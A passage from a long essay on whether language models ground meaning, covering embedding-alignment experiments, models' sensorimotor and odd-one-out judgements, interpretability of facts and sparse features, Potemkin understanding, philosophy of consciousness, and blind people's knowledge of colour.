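Fodor and Lepore objected that positions are comparable only if the spaces have the same dimensions. One person might have more neurons than another, and a neuron in one brain might respond to something that no single neuron in the other does. We could call two dimensions the same if both represented sweetness, but then we would already need to know what makes a dimension represent sweetness, which the theory was supposed to explain.

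Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered in *Content and Cluster Analysis* (2000) that we should compare distances instead of positions. Here are two small networks with different numbers of units:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| apple | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 4) |
| pear | (3, 0) | (1, 2, 6) |
| cricket ball | (0, 6) | (4, 2, 0) |

No column in A corresponds to a column in B. But in A the apple is 3 from the pear and 6 from the ball, and the pear is √45 ≈ 6.7 from the ball. In B the distances are

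√(1² + 2² + 2²) = 3, √(4² + 2² + 4²) = 6 and √(3² + 0² + 6²) ≈ 6.7,

so the two networks arrange the three objects in the same way. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort colours, giving them different numbers of hidden units and different ways of encoding the input. The distances among the networks' internal states turned out to be similar. Since similarity comes in degrees, this also gives conceptual role theorists a way to say how close two people's concepts are without requiring every link to match.

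However, three towns could also be 3, 6 and 6.7 km apart, so the distances alone don't determine what the features represent. Laakso and Cottrell had to show both networks the same things to know that the first row was the apple in each, so their comparison relied on a connection to the world. More recent experiments try to do without that connection.

### Large renaming tests

These experiments amount to large-scale renaming tests. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes for a text or an image, and similar things usually get similar numbers. The researchers take two sets of embeddings, without being told which items correspond, and try to match them by the relations within each set.

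Roads and Love did this in 2020 for concepts such as everyday objects. According to Ramidi and Scharp's *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), one set of embeddings came from which words occur together in text, and another from which things occur together in images. For each possible pairing of the two sets, Roads and Love measured how well the similarities within one set agreed with those within the other. Correct pairings stood out more as the number of concepts grew, partly because doubling the number of concepts roughly quadruples the number of similarities to match. Ten concepts have 45 similarities, for example, and twenty have 190.

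Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, studied whole passages instead of single concepts. They gave a million passages to one text encoder and a different million to another, then trained a system, vec2vec, to translate between the two kinds of embedding. They trained a second network to distinguish translations from real embeddings, and vec2vec learned to produce translations that this network misclassified as real. They also trained vec2vec to recover the original embedding after translating it there and back, and to preserve the similarities between passages.

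To test vec2vec, Jha and colleagues had it translate the embedding of a new passage, then looked for the closest match among 8,192 embeddings from the other encoder. Three of the ten pairs of encoders were so alike that this worked without translation. For the other seven, matching untranslated embeddings was no better than guessing, while matching translated ones found the right passage 82% to 100% of the time. Removing the requirement to keep similarities the same cut accuracy for one pair from 91% to zero, but so did removing the round trip. Accuracy was much lower with CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions, ranging from zero to 72%.

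These figures come from the best of several training runs. When Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) averaged over runs in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, vec2vec did only a little better than chance. Their own method made almost no errors on the same texts. They also tried the harder task of matching images with text, using seven vision models and three language models that had been trained separately.

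Their method groups the images into 30 clusters and the captions into another 30. It then looks for the pairing of clusters under which the similarities agree best, much as in the puzzle with pips and smoke. *RankAlign* (2026), which pairs whole classes of images with words, calls this kind of search blind matching. Schnaus and colleagues use the rough match to work out how to rotate one space onto the other. They then pair individual images with captions, correct the rotation, and repeat. None of the images used for fitting had its caption in the text collection.

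The score is the share of captions that rank above the correct one, which is 0 for a perfect match and 0.5 for guessing. The average was 0.154, so in a set of 1,000 captions about 154 would rank ahead of the right one. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 0.0006. The method also sorted pictures into ten classes with an average accuracy of 47.4%, compared with 10% for guessing. Relations alone were thus enough to match pictures to broad categories and kinds of scene, but rarely to the exact caption.

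A month later, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, greatly reduced the errors by pooling several encoders. All the vision models had seen the same images, so their embeddings could be merged item by item, and likewise for the text models. This evened out some of the individual encoders' oddities. They counted a match as a failure if it scored above 0.05. Matching one vision model with one text model had failed in 68 of 105 attempts. With pooling, none of the 105 failed, and the average score fell from 0.1457 to 0.0099, which means about ten wrong captions in 1,000 ranked ahead of the right one. On ten image classification datasets, though, average accuracy rose only from 10.9% to 19.6%.

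These results bear on another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments. They imagined giving a system endless English text and a large pile of photographs, with no connection between the two, then asking it how many dogs in a picture were jumping. They thought the system could not answer, because the form of English sentences contains no information about what the sentences refer to in the world. The experiments show that form does contain some of this information, at least in text that describes scenes, as these captions did. Schnaus and colleagues warn that much of the text on the web is less suitable. Counting jumping dogs would also take more detail than the matches provide.

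Putnam's problem also arises in practice. Yin and colleagues report that their method can find a high-scoring pairing whose matches are wrong, so a good structural fit doesn't guarantee the right interpretation. To detect such cases without known pairs, they check whether other encoders support the same matches.

Researchers still disagree about how similar the two kinds of space are. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that capable networks are converging on the same representation of reality, whatever data they learn from. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* by comparing the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1,024 images with those of its caption. On the better captions, vision and language models agreed on slightly more than three neighbours in ten, compared with about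 one in a hundred by chance and about five in ten for two models of the same kind.

Ramidi and Scharp accept the shared structure but not the Platonic explanation, and they offer dragons as a counterexample. In English and Portuguese, the word for dragon lies close to the words for serpent and monster, and pictures of dragons lie close to pictures of serpents and monsters, even though dragons don't exist. So a match between two spaces can show that two representations correspond without showing that either refers to anything real.

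### Who does the interpreting?

A scientist can read past rainfall from a tree's rings, but nobody supposes that the rings mean anything to the tree. The same could be true of embeddings. Jha and colleagues showed that, for some pairs of encoders, someone who stole only the embeddings of a company's emails could translate them from one encoder to the other and recover part of the content of as many as 80% of the emails. This doesn't show that the encoder's states were about that content before the thief interpreted them, and Floridi and colleagues would say that the thief supplied the meaning.

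The comparison with tree rings is only partly fair, since a tree doesn't use its rings to predict rain, while a language model uses its internal relations to produce text. On this basis, Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, gives relations and history separate roles. A history of human use can connect the word "Paris" to a city, but the relations among a model's states, not that history, explain how it writes about Paris in France in one conversation and Paris in Texas in another. Rhee concludes that language models may have a derivative form of reference that depends on both history and relations.

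Ramidi and Scharp suggest that the right relations are enough for grounding if they came about in the right way. For example, words for mountains and trails occur together because people encounter mountains and trails together and write about them. This answers Newman's objection, because an interpreter can no longer make up the relation between the words and the world. But it adds causes to the original theory, which held that relations among features were enough.

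They also give the octopus a camera. It takes pictures, arranges them by similarity, and tries to match this arrangement to the one it learned from the islanders' words. If it finds a good match, it could work out what a coconut looks like without ever having seen one. The octopus can now interpret the words itself, using what it learned from the cable, since it could not have learned from the pictures alone which things the islanders call coconuts. But the camera didn't change the relations among its words. Anyone who thinks "coconut" begins to refer to coconuts only at this point must therefore attribute this to the camera or the matching, not to those relations.

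## What do language models show about features learned from text?

Researchers can now measure how much language models have learned about objects from text. A model might not have learned some of an object's features, or it might have learned them but fail to use them. Most experiments test for these failures with questions that psychologists have already asked people, while others examine the numbers inside the models.

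### Smelling a flower

Thousands of people have rated words by answering questions such as how much they experience a flower by smelling it or by moving their torso. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, put the same questions to four language models for about 4,442 words. Of the 18 dimensions rated, six were about the senses, including sensations inside the body, and five were about actions with parts of the body such as the hands or legs. The other seven were not tied to any particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant a thing is or how easy it is to imagine.

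People disagree about such ratings, so no model could match everyone. Xu and colleagues therefore tested whether a model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other. The table counts the dimensions on which each model met this standard:

| Model | Trained on | General (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
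| Gemini | text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |

The text-only models still learned something about the senses and movement. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, correlates the models' ratings with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and 0 is no relation. GPT-3.5's correlation was over 0.90 for pleasantness, but it was 0.38 for leg actions and 0.27 for vision.

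Xu and colleagues also compared how people and models arrange words based on several ratings at once. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, for instance, but people consider pasta more like noodles. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people's arrangements almost as closely on sensory ratings as on general ones, but much less closely on movement ratings. The two Google models matched people much less closely on both sensory and movement ratings than on general ones.

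Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about movement than about sights and sounds, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Their results can't distinguish between these explanations. The ratings also measure less than knowledge of an object's attributes. They record how strongly people experience an apple through taste, but not what it tastes like, so a model could know that apples are sweet and still rate taste too low.

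### What pictures add

GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, and its ratings for vision correlated with people's at 0.76, compared with 0.27 for GPT-3.5. For how easy things are to imagine, the correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.91. The improvement was generally largest on dimensions closely related to vision in people's ratings. This relationship accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but only 26% from PaLM to Gemini.

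That is good evidence that pictures helped, but the models in each pair also differed in other ways, many of which their developers haven't made public. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask whether sounds or smells would help as much as pictures, since vision may dominate the other senses. They propose predicting people's judgements with separate models of text, images and sounds, which would show how much each contributes.

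A model that can process images doesn't necessarily rate visual experience as people do. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of −0.08 between people's visual ratings and those of GPT-4o-mini, which is newer than GPT-4 and accepts images. Models may also make too little use of images. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gave six vision-language models text and images that disagreed. The models shifted towards the more reliable source, but only 11% to 82% as strongly as an ideal observer would, and many answers copied the text. In a related experiment, a robot's controller never learned to use a visual tag that identified the task in every training image, because the written instruction already specified the task.

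### Apple, pear or cricket ball?

Another way to find out which features matter to someone is to show them three objects and ask which is the odd one out. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) used this task with 1,854 everyday objects. In an earlier project, people had judged about 4.7 million of the roughly 1.06 billion possible sets of three. Du and colleagues gave the same sets to ChatGPT-3.5 as names and short descriptions, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 as pictures, which is how people had seen them.

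They then worked backwards from the choices to the features. Each object receives a list of numbers, none of them negative, and a computer adjusts these until they predict the choices well. Here are invented numbers for three objects:

| | food | red | round |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| pear | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| cricket ball | 0 | 1 | 1 |

To find how similar two objects are, multiply their numbers in each column and add the results. The apple and pear score 2.25 + 0 + 0.5 = 2.75, the apple and ball score 2, and the pear and ball score 0.5. The most similar pair usually stays together, and the chance that the ball is the odd one out is

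e^2.75 / (e^2.75 + e^2 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.63.

Removing the column for red lowers the score for the apple and ball to 1. The chance that the ball is the odd one out then rises to 0.78, while the chance for the pear falls from 0.30 to 0.14. So a system that ignored colour would group the apple with the ball less often.

The real choices produced 66 dimensions for people and 66 for each model. Of these, 31 of ChatGPT's and 42 of Gemini's closely matched a human dimension. ChatGPT had dimensions for animals, food and vehicles, and it separated some things that people grouped together, such as fruits and vegetables. A simple classifier using ChatGPT's dimensions put 83% of objects in the correct category out of 18, compared with 87% using the human dimensions and about 10% by chance. But neither model had the human dimensions for *red* and *black*.

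Colour rarely affected ChatGPT's choices, but ChatGPT may still have had information about the colour of apples. The comparison with people was also slightly unfair, because ChatGPT read general descriptions while people looked at photographs. People might have paid less attention to colour too if they had only read the descriptions. Gemini saw the photographs, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

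People's judgments also vary, which makes them an imperfect standard. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used language models' internal representations to predict people's odd-one-out choices. The predictions fell short of a ceiling of about 68%, which was set by how much people agreed with each other. In *AI‐Enhanced Semantic Feature Norms for 786 Concepts*, people disagreed on about 40% of the questions about whether a thing had a given property. A "human" list of an apple's features is therefore partly an average of different people's differing lists.

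### Having a feature and using it

A system's features may also depend on how someone asks about them. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) compared a GPT-3 model's odd-one-out choices with lists of features from people and from the model. The similarities behind the model's choices accounted for 82% of the variance in the similarities from people's lists, but less than half of the variance in the similarities from its own lists. People's judgements were more consistent from one task to another.

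Newer models show a related gap with abstract words. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for four properties or associations for each of 293 words such as "justice". They sorted the answers into sensory and motor properties, feelings, social properties and associations with other words. The models mentioned feelings less than people did and word associations more. The best model's answers correlated with people's at about 0.38, whereas those of two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97.

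The models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate how strongly words relate to colour, emotion, morality and other dimensions. The best correlation was about 0.76, against a human ceiling of 0.87. On the 93 words shared by both tasks, the models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing. Larger models tended to do better at rating, but not at listing.

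The models could therefore often judge how emotional a word was even when they didn't mention emotion and people did. This may not be a failure of understanding, since someone who says "courts" and "laws" when they hear "justice" may understand it as well as someone who says "anger". Training a model to be a helpful assistant may also affect what it lists, since models without this training were moderately closer to people. The 293 words were all abstract, so the gap could be smaller for concrete words like "apple".

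Wu and colleagues showed that training could close much of the gap in sensory and motor ratings. They trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others. The match between its arrangement of the words and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the match for English words to 0.58, while training on the same kind of information in question-and-answer form helped only a little. For "shouter", the original model gave fairly similar ratings to all the senses and parts of the body. After training on English ratings, it rated hearing and the mouth highly, as people do.

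The ratings came from people with bodies, so training on them added some information about bodily experience. But the model had to extend it to words whose ratings weren't in the training data, using information it already had about those words, so text had probably supplied more than the first test showed.

### Who owns Beats Music?

Researchers can find out how a model uses a fact by tracing the fact through the model's layers. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, keeps a list of numbers for each word or part of a word in the text. Each layer changes these lists through *attention*, which copies information from one position in the text to another, and *feed-forward* units, which add information at a single position.

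In 2023 Mor Geva and colleagues studied how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They found roughly these steps:

1. In the early layers, feed-forward units add many attributes of Beats Music at the last part of its name, whether or not the sentence needs them.
2. Information about "is owned by" moves to the end of the sentence.
3. In later layers, attention at the end of the sentence picks out the attribute that fits, which is *Apple*.

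To test this account, they blocked attention between particular positions in some layers and measured how much less likely the right answer became. They also translated each list of numbers into the words it made most likely, and found more of the subject's attributes in later layers.

The first step resembles Minsky's polyneme, since one name brings up many properties at once. Picking out one attribute is a little like reading a slot in a frame, but the model has no slot labelled OWNER. In 2024 Bilal Chughtai, Alan Cooney and Neel Nanda found that several parts of a model can each contribute to such an answer, and that none of them has to find it alone. Suppose the sentence is "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some parts favour anything associated with the Colosseum, while others favour any country. With invented scores, they add up like this:

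| | Italy | Rome | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| support from "Colosseum" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| support from "country" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Italy wins because it gets support from both.

A model may be able to recall a fact stored this way in only one direction. Also in 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often couldn't answer questions that started from B. Quillian's program could search a semantic network from either end of a link, but a model that collects attributes at the name "Beats Music" won't necessarily find Beats Music when it starts from "Apple". The model can often use the fact if it's in the prompt, so the limit is more in recall than in reasoning.

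### Sparse features

The numbers inside a language model rarely stand for one thing each. A model can represent more features than it has numbers by giving each feature a *direction*, meaning a particular pattern across many of them. Suppose a model has only two numbers but uses three directions:

- red = (1, 0)
- sweet = (−0.5, 0.87)
- heavy = (−0.5, −0.87)

Something red and sweet then has the state (0.5, 0.87). Neither number means "red" or "sweet" by itself.

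A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover the directions from a large collection of states. It describes each state x as a sum of directions d, each multiplied by a strength f that can't be negative:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training minimises the error plus a penalty that grows with the total of the strengths. In the example, red 1, sweet 1 and heavy 0 give the right state, but so do red 2, sweet 2 and heavy 1, because the three directions cancel out when added in equal amounts. The penalty is smaller for the first description, which has a total of 2 instead of 5. Across millions of states, the penalty pushes the autoencoder towards directions that can describe each state with only a few active features. People then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

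A feature's label is a guess, so researchers test it by changing the feature's strength while the model runs. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for the Golden Gate Bridge, both in text in several languages and in photographs. When they set the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its own physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature clearly affected what the model wrote about the bridge, but this false answer is poor evidence that the model understood bridges.

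Chlapanis and colleagues looked for broader features in two models from Google's Gemma 3 family. They took 425 nouns, wrote ten sentences ending in each, and removed the last word. They recorded which features were active just before the missing noun, then checked whether the strength of these features matched people's ratings of other words. For most rated dimensions, the best feature correlated with the ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8. Some features tracked sensory ratings better than the model's own answers did, so the model had information that its answers didn't fully reflect.

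When Chlapanis and colleagues fixed the best social feature at a high strength in the smaller model, the share of social properties in its lists rose by 14.7%. The best sensory feature raised the share of sensory and motor properties by 5.3%. But some of these features also responded to unrelated words, and changing them didn't make the lists as a whole more like people's. A sparse autoencoder only approximately describes a model's states, so it may miss features the model has.

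### Potemkin villages

People usually take a good definition as a sign of understanding. If someone explains that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables, we expect them to recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this inference works because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 will usually define a haiku that way and write one that way too.

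Mancoridis and colleagues state this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks each possible example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions such that any person who agrees with f* on all of them agrees with f* everywhere. A model has *Potemkin understanding*, named after Potemkin villages (fronts with nothing behind them), if it answers the keystone questions correctly but its f differs from f* somewhere else.

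Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify, write and edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly. The overall failure rates were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and afterwards recognised that it didn't.

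The figure of 0.55 means that the models got about 28% of the classification questions wrong. Guessing gets half of these questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make guessing score 1. A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, gives rates of 0.28, 0.20 and 0.20 for the three tasks, half the paper's figures. Its author regrets that the paper has no human baseline, but doubts that people would fail 20% to 30% of the time and accepts the result as some evidence that the models generalise badly.

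The lack of a human baseline matters most for the psychology questions, where the models had to judge whether posts from an online forum showed particular biases. People who can define the sunk cost fallacy may well disagree about whether a stranger has committed it. Mancoridis and colleagues support their comparison between models and people with examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they don't measure how often people make other mistakes.

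In another test, models produced an example of a concept and later judged whether the example fit. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, scored 0.03. But high consistency didn't guarantee correct answers. In a further test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, then answered and graded them. On the same kind of scale, o3-mini's failure rate was 0.66.

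This last procedure counts any disagreement between a model's answer and its later grade as a misunderstanding. In one example, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked its answer wrong. But a person who understands cousins could also make this mistake by losing count of the generations.

These tests check for the problem McDermott complained about, in which a program stores a fact without "noticing" it. If a model can define a haiku but can't recognise one, its definition is too weakly connected to the rest of what it does. However, the models Mancoridis and colleagues tested are now old, and the concepts tested were poems and economic strategies rather than physical objects. The results show that a good definition of an apple isn't enough evidence of competence with apples, but they don't show how competent current models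 are.

### Three kinds of competence

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by the philosophers Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz, proposes judging understanding by the connections inside a model. At the first of its three levels, conceptual understanding, a model connects the different ways a thing can appear. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a good example, since it responds to both text about the bridge and pictures of it.

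At the second level, a model also connects facts about the world and keeps track of changes. A model that has learned who owns Beats Music is partly there, but it should also be able to update its answer when told the company has been sold. Small networks trained on moves in the board game Othello can keep track of the board as pieces change colour. When researchers changed a network's internal record of the board, it predicted moves that suited the altered position.

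The third level is principled understanding, which replaces many memorised facts with a procedure that explains them. In one experiment, a small network learned to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock. It first memorised the sums in its training data, which is equivalent to Yudkowsky's stored sums. It later developed a general method that also worked for new sums, as a program that adds would.

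For objects like apples, the evidence is strongest for the first level. Models have features that respond to objects and influence what the models write about them, and their similarity judgements resemble people's in many ways. Models also recall objects' attributes, which supports part of the second level. Evidence for the third level is harder to find with everyday objects. A model would need something like the principle that paint changes an apple's colour without ripening it, and would have to use this principle rather than remember similar examples.

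Beckmann and Queloz also warn that models often have several mechanisms working in parallel on the same task. A model might answer one question about apples by a general method and the next by a crude association, so finding the general method in one case doesn't show that the model always uses it.

### Ratings without a tongue

A language model might match people on all of these tests, and it would still be unclear whether its states are about apples. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that missing grounding doesn't automatically disqualify models as explanations of the human mind, and that measurable differences should decide whether it does. If a text-only model and one with senses represented concepts the same way, we would have little reason to say that grounding mattered for explaining behaviour. But if reference depends partly on history, as Coelho Mollo and Millière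 hold, ratings that match people's can't show that a model refers to apples.

Critics can also explain the models' good results without accepting that models refer to anything. *Language writ large* suggests that some of the coherence in a model's answers comes from constraints in language itself, which become visible at a very large scale. Xie and Alanwar compare words to entries in a community's shared codebook. Text contains the codes and the relations among them, while the senses supply what each person associates with a code. On their view, a model can learn which things are similar but has to infer from other words what a perceiver would sense.

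Changing a feature inside a model provides evidence that a questionnaire can't. If strengthening a feature makes the model write about a bridge, then the feature helps produce that text. But to establish that the feature meets Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions for reference, researchers would also need to show why training preserved it.

The ratings are even weaker evidence about experience. In their published example instructions, Xu and colleagues ask the model how exciting "human beings think each word is", so a perfect score would show that the model can predict people's answers. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of sensations and movements became much more like people's after training, even though the training gave it no tongue, nose or legs.

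## Does understanding an object require experiencing it?

A system could perfectly predict how people rate the taste of apples without tasting one. Whether this leaves a gap in its understanding depends on what kind of experience understanding requires. The woman who has read every book on mangosteens has never eaten one. But she is conscious, whereas a computer might have no experience of anything. Someone who believes that understanding requires a conscious mind, but not tasting the particular fruit, could reasonably think that she understands mangosteens and the computer doesn't.

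### Searle and Harnad on consciousness

The word "apples" on a shopping list is about apples only because people read it that way. Searle called this derived intentionality. The shopper's own thought about apples doesn't need a reader, so its intentionality is intrinsic. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle argued that a state can have intrinsic intentionality only if it is conscious or could become conscious. Someone's belief that apples grow on trees qualifies even when they aren't thinking about it, because they could bring it to mind.

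Searle's reason was that people always think of a thing in some particular way. A man who has never heard the Latin name may want an apple without wanting a fruit of *Malus domestica*, although they are the same thing. Searle held that only the man's conscious point of view can settle which way he is thinking of it, not facts about his behaviour or neurons. On this theory, a frame for apples in a machine that could never be conscious is like the shopping list, however many slots the frame has.

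However, a program could also keep separate, unlinked frames for APPLE and MALUS-DOMESTICA and act on one without acting on the other. Searle would call this a difference in syntax. His theory also conflicts with Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, in which cells in the visual system can represent edges. Nobody can bring the state of one of these cells to mind, so Searle would have to deny that the cell represents anything by itself.

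By 2010 Searle was describing the Chinese room as proof that running a program isn't enough for consciousness or intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the original argument was about understanding and doesn't directly support the claim about consciousness. Someone who separates understanding from consciousness could hold that a program understands Chinese without being conscious, or that a robot is as conscious as a dog without understanding any language.

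Harnad connects them with a formula:

meaning = grounding + feeling

Grounding here is the ability to recognise and handle apples, and feeling is what it is like to have apples in mind when using the word "apple". A robot that did everything people do with apples without feeling anything would have grounded words, but it wouldn't mean anything by them. Harnad doesn't think anyone could be sure that a robot felt nothing, because people can be certain only of their own feelings. The best available evidence that it did feel would be its ability to do everything a person can.

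Harnad's formula requires a conscious thinker, but not experience of each object. The feeling it refers to is what it feels like to think about something, and it feels like something to think about uranium even though hardly anyone has touched it. It is less clear what feeling contributes to meaning. Suppose two robots apply "apple" to the same things and make the same mistakes, but only one of them feels anything. Their words seem to be about the same fruit. Harnad would say that only the robot that feels means anything by the word, but this comes close to making feeling part of the definition of "meaning".

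In *No Consciousness?*, Masi (2026) goes further and says that meaning "is nothing but qualia", the felt qualities of experience. One of his examples is the drawing that people can see either as a vase or as two faces. The ink stays the same when the viewer's interpretation changes, so he concludes that a mind must supply the meaning. The example shows that the ink doesn't determine its interpretation, but not that the interpreter has to be conscious, since a program could also switch between the labels "vase" and "faces".

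### Mary and the color red

The best-known argument that physical facts leave out experience comes from the philosopher Frank Jackson. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), he imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour, including which wavelengths come from a ripe tomato and what they do to the eye and brain. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought she would obviously learn what it is like to see red. Since she already knew all the physical facts, he concluded that some facts aren't physical.

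Mary has the best possible feature list for red, so if she learns something when she first sees it, no list of physical facts can convey what she learns. But philosophers disagree about what she learns, and their answers have different consequences for a machine.

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis proposed that when Mary first sees red, she gains abilities rather than information. She can now recognise red by sight, remember it and imagine it. In the same way, someone could read everything about riding a bicycle and still be unable to ride one. On this view, someone might have a complete list of an apple's features and still be unable to picture an apple. The missing abilities would be ones a machine could have, and an engineer could try to supply them with a camera, a colour detector and a way to generate images.

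Earl Conee objected that having abilities isn't the same as knowing what red is like. Someone who couldn't visualize red would still know what it was like while staring at a red tomato. If Conee is right, a machine with all of Mary's new abilities might still lack what she learned.

Another reply is that Mary learns an old fact in a new way, like someone who knows that Venus is bright and then learns that the morning star is bright. Brian Loar and others suggested that Mary already knew about the property but gains a new concept of it, which she can get only by seeing red. The entry *colour = red* would then leave out a way of thinking about the apple's colour, but no fact about the apple, and more entries of the same kind wouldn't supply what is missing. A machine would need a state that seeing red produces and that it could then use to think about red. Rapaport's network, which stores a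 record of how apples look beside the word "apple", has roughly this structure. This reply leaves open whether such a state would feel like anything.

### What people born blind know about colour

Like the imaginary Mary, people who are born blind learn about colour without seeing it. *Consensus Paper*, a review of work on abstract concepts, notes that blind adults can tell that red is closer to orange than to green, and can reason about the causes of colour. They know far more than the philosopher John Locke expected. He thought they could learn to say that marigolds are yellow while believing that yellow was a texture.

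Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Each participant sorted cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. Kim and colleagues measured how often each pair of animals ended up in the same pile, and correlated the results for the two groups. They also scored how easily sighted people put each dimension into words, giving higher scores when people described their piles in few words and used the same words as each other.

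| Sorting by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind and sighted people agreed least about colour and most about shape, which suggests that blind people don't learn about appearance mainly by remembering what sighted people tell them. If they did, they should have done best on colour, because sighted people labelled their colour piles with words like "white" or "black and white", while their descriptions of shapes were long and varied.

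Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people work out much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Their participants' answers support this. Asked to choose between scales, feathers, skin and fur, 90% of blind participants correctly chose feathers for pigeons, but 30% chose fur for elephants and 50% chose fur for hippos, as one might expect of mammals. For sharks, 55% chose scales, compared with 20% of sighted people, most of whom chose skin. Sharks do have scales, though they are too fine to see easily. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich differed most in shape, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird.

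This kind of inference doesn't work for colour, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white. But blind people may also know less about animals' colours for other reasons. Locke thought that a blind person could understand a description of a shape because they had felt shapes, but could connect "white" only to other words. Kim and colleagues couldn't rule this out. They replied that even a blind four-year-old, Kelli, knew that people can perceive colour only with their eyes. This shows that blind children learn something about colour, but Locke could still be right about why "polar bears are white" is hard to remember. Another possible reason is that people seldom mention animals' colours. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, replied to Kim and colleagues that sighted people's language is a poor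 guide to animals' typical colours.

A 2021 follow-up tested explanations as well as facts. Only about half the blind participants said that bananas were yellow, compared with all the sighted ones. But the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can’t See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) reports that blind participants understood as well as sighted participants that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Both groups also thought that two stop signs were more likely to match in colour than two cars, because a stop sign's colour serves a purpose. A causal model adds this sort of knowledge to a feature list. Marina Bedny, the senior author, concluded that conversation conveys a deep understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts about what colour things are.

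Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours 60 objects were likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and painkillers. In each pair, having many colours helped one object do its job, such as by attracting children or indicating flavours. Both groups estimated more colours for these objects. Blind individuals' estimates correlated with the sighted average at 0.59, compared with 0.72 for sighted individuals.

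Blind and sighted participants often explained their answers differently. One sighted participant said of fairy tale books, "The ones we own are colorful." A blind participant said the books were for children and colours grab a child's attention. Such explanations suggest that blind people reason from what an object is for, though some could have heard that fairy tale books are colourful and thought of the reason afterwards.

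Hauptman and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4 that they describe as text-only. Its estimates correlated at about 0.5 with those of people in either group. When it explained its answer for instruction manuals, it wrote that most of the ones it had "seen" had a base colour, an accent colour and black text. A model with no access to images hadn't seen any manuals, so a system's statements about its own experience aren't good evidence that it has any.

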